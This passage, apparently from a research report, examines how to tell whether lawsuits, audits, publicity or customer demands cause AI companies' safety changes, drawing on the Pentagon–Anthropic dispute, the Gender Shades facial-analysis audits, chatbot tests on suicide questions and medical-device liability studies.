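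The result on everyday chats matters more for attribution than the size of the gains. Ordinary users didn't notice a difference in those chats, so making the product better for them is an unlikely motive for the summaries. Concern for people in crisis, fear of lawsuits, reassurance for parents and earlier planning all remain possible explanations. On the day of the parents' suit, OpenAI wrote that it was researching how to make safeguards work across multiple conversations, and gave the example of someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. If that research was already under way before the suit, the suit didn't prompt it, though it may have sped up the work that led to the summaries nine months later.

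Business demand is an especially poor explanation for a system that writes notes about conversations. A company that wants its supplier to delete conversations quickly might well object to such a system.

### Features that cost the company money

If a safety feature increases sales, a profit-seeking company will launch it with or without pressure. One that drives away users or revenue needs some other explanation, and is therefore better evidence of pressure. The reasoning fits in one line. Let V be what the feature would add to revenue in normal times, C its cost, including lost usage, and P the losses it averts by reducing commercial pressure. A company that cares only about profit launches the feature when

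V + P > C

If a feature's earnings from customers (V) exceed its cost (C), its launch gives no information about P, the other losses the company expects it to avert. If V is smaller than C, a company that launches the feature for profit must expect P to be at least C − V. Suppose a time limit for teenagers costs $12 million a year in lost advertising revenue and earns $2 million from parents. The company must then expect it to avert at least $10 million a year in other losses.

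| Feature | Likely effect on ordinary revenue | Evidence of pressure from a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false statements | Raises it | Very weak |
| Audit logs for businesses | Raises it | Weak, since buyers will pay for them |
| Safety summaries | Little or none | Moderate, since they cost money to build and run |
| Daily limits for teenagers | Lowers it | Strong |

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers, which turned away existing users, belongs with the last of these.

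The test depends on estimating C correctly. Losing teenage users may cost a company little if few of them pay and each conversation costs money to generate. A feature can also reduce revenue this year but protect it later, for example by making the company more attractive to investors or advertisers. P may include the threat of regulation, so the test can show that a company was under pressure without identifying the source. Some companies also accept a loss because they think it is the right thing to do, in which case P could be zero.

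### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful customer can push for fewer safeguards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the Pentagon's use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

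Anthropic's concessions are unusually easy to attribute to the customer's demand. The demand came first, and the two sides exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. No better explanation is apparent for Anthropic's offer to give up most of its restrictions in the middle of that negotiation.

The two limits that remained are a harder case. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without them. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic later estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood in full, although as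 a plaintiff it had reason to estimate high.

By the cost test, Anthropic must have had a strong reason to keep the limits. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The company also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Anthropic could have refused on principle, but it could also have hoped that employees and other customers would value the refusal, and that it would win more contracts than it lost.

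Purchasing records allow a partial check. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Yet Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that adoption of Anthropic accelerated in March. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that by April, 34.4% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI.

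| Month in 2026 | Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI | Gain since the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 16.4 points behind | |
| February | 11 points behind | 5.4 points |
| March | 4.6 points behind | 6.4 points |
| April | 2.1 points ahead | 6.7 points |

Anthropic was already gaining on OpenAI by more than five points a month in February, and the government didn't act until the 27th. Later gains were about one point a month faster, which is too little to credit to the dispute when so much else was changing. The records are better evidence against a widespread loss of customers. Even that evidence is limited, because a court suspended the measures on March 26 and businesses that don't work for the government had less to fear from them.

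Anthropic's rivals made it easier for the Pentagon to insist on its terms. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Some of these companies may never have asked for safeguards, so the agreements don't show that the Pentagon made all eight abandon them. OpenAI did negotiate its own terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* says that chief executive Sam Altman committed to human responsibility for the use of force, which is close to existing Pentagon policy and falls short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

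Like any customer, the Pentagon could cancel its contract, but it also had a government's power to order contractors to avoid a supplier. Two courts have described its motive differently. In an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. The California court concluded in August that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public. If the California court is right, a company that refused the same terms quietly might have lost only its contract.

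The courts are split as of late 2026. On August 27 the California court ruled that the measures it reviewed were unlawful, including a designation under one procurement statute. On September 25 the appeals court upheld a designation under another statute, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. A win there would not restore Anthropic's contract, because even the California ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

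## What does comparing companies add?

If one AI company faces a lawsuit and a similar company does not, the second company's behavior gives some idea of what the first would have done without the suit. Both benefit from the same advances in AI, and their managers read the same news. Comparing them can therefore rule out explanations that one company's timeline can't, but only if the companies are similar and the suit against one does not affect the other.

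### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences compares the change at a company exposed to a trigger with the change over the same period at a company without that exposure. The estimate is

(exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The table uses invented counts of safety launches.

| | Six months before the suit | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
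| Company facing the suit | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Similar company, no suit | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The suit appears to have produced 8 − 4 = 4 extra launches, whereas comparing only the first company's launches before and after the suit would have given an estimate of eight. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the companies and anything that added the same number of launches to both, such as better models or industry-wide news coverage.

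The method assumes that the two companies would have gained the same number of launches, four each, if neither had been sued. Nobody can observe this, but earlier periods offer a partial check. If the first company had already been gaining two more launches than the second every six months, it would probably have done so again, and the estimated effect of the suit would fall from four to two. Even a perfect match in earlier periods would not prove the assumption, because the first company may have been about to release a product for teenagers that needed new safeguards anyway.

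The comparison is also harder when companies differ in size. Suppose a large company goes from 20 launches to 30 after a suit, while a small one without a suit goes from four to eight. By the formula, the suit added six launches. But the small company doubled its launches, and if the large one would also have doubled without the suit, it would have reached 40, so the suit reduced its launches by ten. Researchers have to decide whether companies' launches tend to grow by similar numbers or by similar percentages, and in this example the choice reverses the result.

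Small counts also make the estimate very noisy. If launches arrive at random, the estimate's standard error is the square root of the sum of the table's counts (6 + 14 + 5 + 9), or about 5.8. Chance alone could then easily produce an estimate of four extra launches.

### Building a comparison company

Often no single company is a good match for the one exposed to the trigger. In the synthetic control method, researchers instead use a weighted average of several companies, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. They choose the weights so that the average resembles the exposed company as closely as possible before the trigger, then use it to predict what that company would have done without the trigger. Such an average can't exceed its largest member, so if ChatGPT has more users than any rival, no weighted average of rivals will match its user count.

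Researchers run a placebo test to see whether the gap between the real and the synthetic company is unusually large. They treat each of the other companies as if it had been sued, and measure its gap in the same way. The p-value is the share of all the companies, including the sued one, with a gap at least as large as the sued company's. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) applies this test to California's 1988 cigarette tax increase. With 39 states, the p-value is 1/39, or about 0.026, the lowest the test can give.

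With one sued company among six, the p-value can't be below 1/6, or about 17%, however large the company's response. If even one rival has a larger gap, it rises to 33%. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 20 companies, and few markets for AI models have 20 comparable ones. Lei and Sudijono propose a test that leaves out two units at a time and gives finer p-values. In their simulations with 30 states, it raised fewer false alarms than the theory allows. But for six companies and a 5% threshold, it guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most one in six.

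The placebo test also assumes that every company was equally likely to be the exposed one. That may be reasonable for an earthquake, but a chatbot with more users will probably attract more lawsuits. If one company had a 60% chance of being the defendant, a test that accounted for this couldn't give a p-value below 60%. Lei and Sudijono found that their own result for California could lose significance once some states' chances differed from an equal share by a factor of about 1.4. AI companies' chances of facing a suit surely differ by more than that.

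### The Gender Shades audits

The closest AI example of such a comparison concerns facial analysis, and the trigger was bad publicity rather than a lawsuit. In May 2017, for an audit called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) could identify people in more than 1,200 photographs as male or female. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the error rates never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men but were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies an anonymised draft on December 19, 2017, and the *New York Times* named the three companies on February 9, 2018.

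*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019, revised 2023) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. By then, all three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates were 8.66% for Amazon and 6.60% for Kairos, similar to the named companies' 2017 rates of 6.2% to 12.1%. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups each program served worst and best.

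| Company | Days from draft to new version | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 66 | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft (named) | 189 | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (named) | 190 | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon (unnamed) | | Not measured | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (unnamed) | | Not measured | 22.5 points |

As recently as November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues cited the re-audit as evidence that public disclosure can give companies an incentive to reduce risks.

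### How much of the improvement came from the audit?

Difference-in-differences needs four numbers, and the re-audit has only three, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how quickly these two companies, which the original audit hadn't named, were improving. If facial analysis was getting better everywhere, some of the improvement at the named companies would have happened without the audit.

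We can still put rough limits on the missing number, the 2017 gap at the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos. The average gap at the named companies fell by about 22 points, from 30 to 7. At Amazon and Kairos it averaged 27 points in 2018. If those two had been as bad as IBM in 2017, their gap would have fallen by seven or eight points, leaving about 15 points of the named companies' improvement to attribute to the audit. For equal progress everywhere to account for all 22 points, the unnamed companies would have needed an average gap of about 49 points in 2017, and their software would have done no better than a coin toss on darker-skinned women. That is possible but unlikely, so equal progress at every company probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

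The companies may not have made equal progress before the audit, however. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight to nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. If so, the work began around the middle of 2017, about six months before IBM received the draft. Puri had a reason to say this, since it made IBM look less negligent, but the results fit his claim. IBM released a new version sooner than the other two companies and improved the least, as one might expect if it had mostly finished its model before seeing the audit. Puri also said that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including her benchmark, so the audit may have affected the timing, the final testing or the announcement.

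The audit probably did more at Microsoft. Microsoft wrote that its update addressed "recent concerns" about accuracy across skin tones, and that its team had begun collecting new training data focused on skin tone, gender and age. Ordinary progress in facial analysis would hardly explain that focus. When Microsoft announced its update, Fortune (2018) reported that Megvii had not publicly commented on whether it would improve Face++ in response to the study. Yet Megvii released its new version of Face++ the day after Microsoft's release and ended with a far smaller gap than IBM, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it isn't working on a problem.

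The dates also make it hard to tell which part of the audit mattered. IBM's release came 66 days after the private draft but only 14 days after the *New York Times* article, so public naming can't have started that project. Microsoft's and Face++'s releases came more than four months after the article. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning about the fault, the auditors would have had to give some companies their results privately and never name them.

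Chance is also hard to rule out with only five companies. The three named companies had the three smallest gaps in 2018. If naming had no effect and the auditors had been equally likely to name any three of the five, there would be a one in ten chance of this result. But the auditors didn't choose at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked the original three for reasons such as market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after learning that it promoted its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades.

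Kairos was not truly unexposed, because its chief executive had written an article about the findings and the company may already have begun improving its software. Civil liberties groups were also pressing Amazon. If this attention had reduced the unnamed companies' errors, the comparison would understate the audit's effect. But their errors were still so high in 2018 that the attention can't have reduced them much by then.

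### What later audits found

The 2019 re-audit then named Amazon and Kairos, so Amazon provided a useful second test. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested software from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). No earlier audit had included Clarifai.

| Company | Gap on gender | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
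| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's gap on gender had been 31.4 points the year before. That test used different photographs, so we can't attribute the whole fall to better software, but Clarifai's large gap on the new photographs suggests that the new test was not simply easy. Amazon had moved from the unnamed group to the named one, and its results improved, as those of the original three companies had. This makes it harder to argue that those three improved only because they were unusual.

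The results on age also allow a comparison between tasks at the same company. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly eliminated their gaps on gender but still had gaps of about 29 points on age. Auditors had publicly tested gender but not age. General progress should have helped with both, and Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors measure. However, age is harder to guess than gender, and there are no earlier results on age to show how much the companies had improved. Clarifai's smaller gap on age is not much of an achievement, since it was right only 55% of the time overall.

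An audit with new faces can also show whether companies improved in general or only on the original photographs. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested several systems on photographs of cricketers. For players from the Global North, it reports that accuracy differed between men and women by nearly 3% for Microsoft and nearly 10% for Face++. These differences are larger than one would hope from the 2018 results, though the test measured something slightly different. Amazon's system, which had the largest gap in 2018, was the most accurate commercial system on average. By then, Amazon had had more than five years to improve it, so the improvement can't all be credited to the 2019 publicity.

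Naming companies has worked less well for transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change in method, because in 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports and gave them credit for anything new they disclosed. The fall is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added several companies.

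Researchers did not score any unnamed companies in the same way, so nobody can subtract the effect of the new indicators. But companies that appeared in both editions faced the same change in indicators, and their results differed widely. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Amazon two. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its score was among the highest. Publicity may have a more lasting effect on a measurable fault, which a company can fix once, than on disclosure, which it has to repeat for every new model.

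### Testing chatbots twice

Researchers could compare chatbots in the same way by asking several of them the same questions before and after a lawsuit. A set of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians have sorted into five levels of risk, comes close to allowing this. McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini these questions in a study published in 2025. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the field, notes that ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some high-risk questions.

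In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five chatbots the same questions, 100 times each by two routes (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). One route was the consumer website. The other was the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach the model without the website's extra safeguards. The table gives their estimates of how often each chatbot answered directly. A direct answer is not always harmful, because some questions ask for support or statistics.

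| Chatbot | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini | 70% | 74% |
| Llama | 77% | 57% |
| Grok | 78% | 49% |
| Claude | 83% | 68% |

ChatGPT answered directly 12 percentage points less often than Grok through the API but 13 points more often on the website. Testing through one route before a lawsuit and the other afterwards could therefore make either company appear to have responded to the lawsuit when nothing had changed. Cantor and colleagues did not compare results over time. The website would be the better place to test for responses to consumer lawsuits, because a company can add a safeguard there without altering the model.

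Versions of the same model can differ just as much. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the 30 questions to three OpenAI models through the API. On the five questions that clinicians rated as high-risk (the second-highest level), GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. GPT-5 came out before the parents' lawsuit of August 2025, and the other two came out after it. Comparing one model from before the suit with one from after would therefore show a rise in direct answers of either 45 or 22 percentage points, depending on the later model. Most of the paper's authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing chatbot for mental health, but the differences among OpenAI's models do not depend on how well the competitor did. Cantor and colleagues found that the next version, GPT-5.3, answered the same five questions directly 61%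 of the time through the API and 41% on the website.

Repeated measurement would help with this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that follow-up audits have often just repeated a one-time test, and describes a system that regularly tests how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek moderate content. A long series of results from before a lawsuit would show how much a company's models normally vary and whether its rivals' models had been changing in similar ways. Researchers would have to start testing before they knew which company would be sued.

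### When rivals respond too

Comparing companies gives a biased estimate if a suit against one company also changes what the others do, which is called spillover. Suppose a suit leads its target to launch six extra safety features and leads each rival, fearing a suit of its own, to launch four. A difference-in-differences estimate would then be two features, although the suit's effect on the target was six. If the rivals responded as strongly as the target, the estimate would be zero, even though the suit had changed the whole industry. The estimate can also be too high, for example if a rival relaxes its safeguards to attract the target's frustrated users.

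Gender Shades relied on competitive pressure among the companies it named. Raji and Buolamwini argue that when an audit names several competitors at once, none wants to be the only one that has not fixed its product. This may make an audit more effective, but it also means we can't treat the responses of IBM, Microsoft and Megvii as three independent results.

The August lawsuit was about ChatGPT, but there are signs that other chatbot companies also responded to it. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that their responses to explicit suicide and self-harm content had improved significantly. Comparing OpenAI with the other three companies might therefore show almost no effect, either because the lawsuit had none or because all four companies reacted to it. General improvement in AI models could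 produce the same pattern.

Comparing different harms at the same company also helps, as with gender and age in facial analysis. Common Sense Media judged the same four chatbots unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people, and said companies had concentrated on detecting suicidal thoughts. This uneven progress suggests that companies deliberately gave priority to suicide, since better models alone would be expected to bring similar gains for conditions such as eating disorders and mania. Lawsuits and news coverage are plausible reasons, but so is the severity of the harm, which would have justified the same priority without any pressure.

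Companies' own accounts rarely separate these explanations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help teenagers plan attacks, and reported that eight did. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, Meta said it had taken steps to address the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features. If a second test showed that all three had improved, Meta's improvement might look like a response to the first test and the others' like ordinary progress, even if the publicity had influenced all three.

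Researchers can reduce spillover by choosing comparison companies that the lawsuit is less likely to affect, such as those that sell only to businesses. But those companies have different products and customers, so researchers have less reason to expect them to follow the same trend as a consumer chatbot company. Each exclusion also leaves fewer companies for a placebo test. With one sued company and five rivals, excluding two rivals raises the lowest possible p-value from 17% to 25%.

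### From many companies to one

As the aspirin example showed, even a perfect comparison of groups can only put limits on the probability that a lawsuit caused a particular launch. Researchers call this the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a company that was sued and launched a feature would not have launched it without the suit. *Probabilities of Causation* (2022) reviews the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition and the limits that Pearl and Jin Tian derived.

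Suppose 60% of sued companies and 40% of unsued companies launch a feature, and which companies face suits is as good as random. Of every 60 launches by sued companies, at most 40 would have happened anyway, so the suits were necessary for at least 20, or one third. In general, if p₁ is the launch rate with a suit and p₀ the rate without one, the limits are

lower limit = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or zero if that is negative

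upper limit = (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁, or one if that is greater

Here the upper limit is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from one third to one. Its value depends on the share of companies, q, that a suit would stop from launching, for instance because their lawyers freeze the project. The probability is then (p₁ − p₀ + q) ÷ p₁.

| Share of companies that a suit would stop from launching | Probability that the suit was necessary for a launch |
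|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 100% |

The lower limit is exact only if suits never prevent launches, an assumption known as monotonicity. The upper limit requires suits to have stopped every company that would otherwise have launched, which is hard to believe. A researcher who thinks legal freezes affect no more than one company in ten can narrow the range to between 33% and 50%. Launch rates alone can't confirm that belief, but interviews with product managers might. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the limits to outcomes with several ordered levels, such as no crisis alert, an alert with a helpline number, and one that also notifies a parent. A researcher could then ask whether a suit was necessary for the stronger form of a feature.

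The assumption that suits are as good as random matters even more. If the sued companies were larger, and 55% of them would have launched the feature without a suit, the lower limit would be 5 ÷ 60, or 8%, even though the observed rates would still be 60% and 40%. The calculation requires the rate at which the sued companies would have launched without a suit, and the unsued companies' rate can stand in for it only if the two groups are alike.

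With so few AI companies, the launch rates are also very uncertain. If three of five companies that were sued and two of five that weren't launch a feature, the rates are again 60% and 40%. But if lawsuits had no effect, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance half the time. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 100 companies in each group.

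A group comparison can still supply a starting probability for studying one company's documents. If the probability of necessity is one third, the odds are 1 to 2. If an internal email is 20 times as likely to exist when the suit was necessary as when it was not, finding that email would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. If the starting probability were 8%, the same email would raise it only to about 65%.

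## What have studies of other industries found?

AI has too few companies and too short a history for a good statistical test of whether scandals and lawsuits lead to safer products. Medical devices offer much more data because manufacturers must notify a regulator before they sell most new devices, the patent office sorts their inventions by purpose, and some lawsuits against them involve thousands of patients. In the studies, publicity about accidents seems to have produced a surge of safety inventions, while lawsuits seem to have delayed new products.

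### A radiation scare and the patents that followed

On October 8, 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The patients were having CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into detailed images. The error began a year earlier, when the hospital reconfigured a scanner. Over the next two years, the *New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

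Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, asked whether the scare changed what manufacturers invented. The scare seems to have changed what patients believed. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients thought CT scans raised their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a 2010 survey.

The patent office files each patent under a technical heading called a subclass, and 140 of these cover devices that use radiation for diagnosis. In their *Online Appendices* (2020), Galasso and Luo say they read the official descriptions and picked out five subclasses on topics such as shielding, exposure control and fault detection. They added the three broader subclasses above those five, which hold patents too general for the narrower ones. These eight safety subclasses contained 234 patents applied for from 2005 to 2015. The other 132 subclasses, with 4,328 patents, served as the comparison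 group.

Bigger hospital budgets or faster computers should have increased both groups of patents, because both concern the same devices. A rise in safety patents alone suggests that manufacturers shifted their research toward safety.

The two groups followed similar trends before the scare. From 2010 onwards, each safety subclass gained 1.78 more patents a year than the roughly 1.63 that the comparison group's trend would predict. Safety patenting therefore rose by about 110%, or some 86 extra patents in six years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 10% to 200%. Estimates from two statistical models designed for counts were 103% and 61%. The response was slow, and the gap in a single year did not become statistically significant until 2013.

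Galasso and Luo worried that the scare had affected the comparison group too. The same 37 patent owners held 87% of the safety patents and 68% of the others, so a company with a fixed budget might have paid for safety research by cutting other work on scanners. Fear of radiation might also have discouraged scanner research in general. Either effect would inflate the estimated rise in safety patents. They therefore compared the safety patents with patents on devices that use no radiation, such as ultrasound machines, and with patents on medical implants. The estimated rise fell from 110% to between 56% and 87%. When they also excluded every owner with patents in both the safety group and the implant group, which removed more than half of the safety patents, it fell to 36% and was only marginally significant. The scare probably increased safety patenting, but the 110% estimate looks high.

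Patents don't always lead to products, so Galasso and Luo also counted the notifications that manufacturers send to the FDA before selling a new device. Notifications for radiation devices rose by about 30% relative to other devices. Most of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned "dose".

Some of the new features were simple, such as a display of the radiation dose or an alert when it passed a threshold. Iterative reconstruction was more ambitious. It is a way of computing images that can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about the method since the 1970s, but it took about 45 minutes to produce an image slice that the standard method produced in 30 seconds. Even after computers became faster, the images looked artificial at first and radiologists needed retraining. Although the scare didn't lead to the method's invention, it may well be why manufacturers invested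 heavily in it after 2009.

If users had become more afraid of radiation, their behaviour should have changed as well. Among older Americans on Medicare, the number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to other imaging. Over the same period, hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Galasso and Luo found no sign of lower payments for scans, which could explain only the drop in procedures, or of cheaper scanners, which could explain only the replacements and upgrades.

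The response was industry-wide. GE made the scanners in the first accidents, and the FDA later found cases involving Toshiba's. Siemens and Philips had no part in the accidents, but their safety patenting also seems to have risen, although the estimate for Philips is imprecise. A study comparing GE with Siemens would therefore probably have found little effect. The 2021 version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that patenting by large and small companies responded about equally, but that large companies introduced more new products.

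### Did users or regulators drive the change?

Regulators also responded to the accidents. The FDA opened an investigation immediately, and Congress held a hearing in February 2010. Galasso and Luo found that, from the last quarter of 2009, the FDA took substantially longer to approve radiation devices than other devices. Subtracting the comparison group doesn't remove the effect of this regulatory attention, because regulators and frightened patients cared about the same features.

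After its investigation, the FDA suggested improvements such as pop-up alerts and better access to dose information, and the manufacturers' trade association turned many of them into standards. Neither the suggestions nor the standards called for iterative reconstruction. Galasso and Luo conclude that regulation may have helped to spread the simple features but can't explain iterative reconstruction, the ambitious one. Two industry insiders told them that doctors had mainly wanted better images before the accidents, and that safety became a leading concern only afterwards.

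Even the simple features came partly from a customer. The chief executive of Cedars-Sinai had sent the FDA a list of changes the hospital wanted in scanners, including dose displays, alerts and password protection. If the FDA relayed requests like these to manufacturers, customer demand acted through regulation, and the two are not rival explanations.

The case against regulation as the cause has gaps, though. Manufacturers may have gone beyond the FDA's suggestions because they expected stricter rules later. The evidence on new products is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from summaries that manufacturers write for the FDA, and they may have mentioned doses more often because reviewers had started asking about them. Customer demand may partly reflect fear of lawsuits, since hospital managers may buy safer machines to reduce their own liability. The study makes a good case that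 something other than existing rules drove the move to iterative reconstruction, but it can't show how much users and the FDA each contributed to the adoption of displays and alerts.

### When liability encourages innovation

The scare brought manufacturers little legal blame. News reports attributed the accidents to technicians from the start, and the FDA concluded that the companies had not broken its rules. Plaintiffs accuse chatbot companies of causing harm directly, so studies of liability may be a better guide to how those companies respond.

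*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the mid-1980s. It estimated that average liability costs raised research and development spending, relative to company size, by 15%, and that very high liability costs lowered it. But innovation may also raise liability costs. Viscusi's later review, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, notes that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, and that causality is hard to determine.

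Changes in state law provide a better test, because inventors didn't choose when the laws changed. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied caps on damages for harms such as pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed such caps. While a cap was in force, inventors applied for about 14% fewer medical device patents, or about four fewer a year in a typical state. The caps had no clear effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which suggests that they didn't just coincide with a general decline in invention.

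In this case the pressure reached manufacturers through their customers. Doctors who fear malpractice suits have a reason to buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, and a cap on damages weakens that reason. The effect was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. A similar mechanism could work for AI if hospitals or schools that deploy chatbots feared lawsuits over them. But much of the effect came from practising doctors who also invent devices, and most AI products have no obvious equivalent to these doctors.

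Neither study measured safety directly. More research spending or more patents could mean better safeguards, but they could also mean faster machines.

### When it leads to withdrawal or delay

Suppliers of materials for medical implants responded to liability by leaving the market. After Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial. The lawsuits cost it more than $40 million over ten years, though it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. In a January 1993 letter reproduced in the paper, DuPont told customers that doing business with implant makers involved "unpredictable and excessive costs". It stopped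 supplying makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers also withdrew.

Patenting of other kinds of implants then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall shows how much the lawsuits affected other implants. Patenting by US companies also fell relative to foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most such suits, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

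Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. Suppose a company licenses a language model to hundreds of small developers, and one of them makes a companion chatbot that harms a teenager. If the developer has no money, the family may sue the company behind the model. If that company earns little from companion chatbots, it may cut off their developers rather than build safeguards. Users might be safer as a result, but a count of new safety features would not reflect the change.

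Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves had a milder and more temporary effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced 215,483 cases, which the courts had grouped into 37 large proceedings. In the product categories that drew these lawsuits, a company had a 37% chance of applying to the FDA with a new product in a year without active litigation. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the chance was about 40% lower, or roughly 22%. Other companies in the same categories also introduced fewer products, though the decline was smaller.

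This is the best evidence so far that lawyers may freeze a project after a company is sued. The number of new products fell soon after litigation began, stayed low whether the litigation was short or long, and began to recover about two years after it ended. The companies kept patenting at their usual rate, so they don't seem to have run out of ideas or money. Industry insiders confirmed to Galasso and Luo that companies worry that plaintiffs will use a redesign against them in court.

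Yet the devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. Lawsuits thus seem to have led companies to launch fewer but safer products, and a researcher who only counted launches would have missed the improvement in safety.

A chatbot company may respond differently because it can change a safeguard overnight without notifying a regulator. Legal caution might therefore delay a safeguard's announcement more than its release. A chatbot update can also reach every user at once, whereas a new model of a medical device can't easily protect patients who already have the old one. Leaving the old version of a chatbot in place during a lawsuit could expose the company to many more claims.

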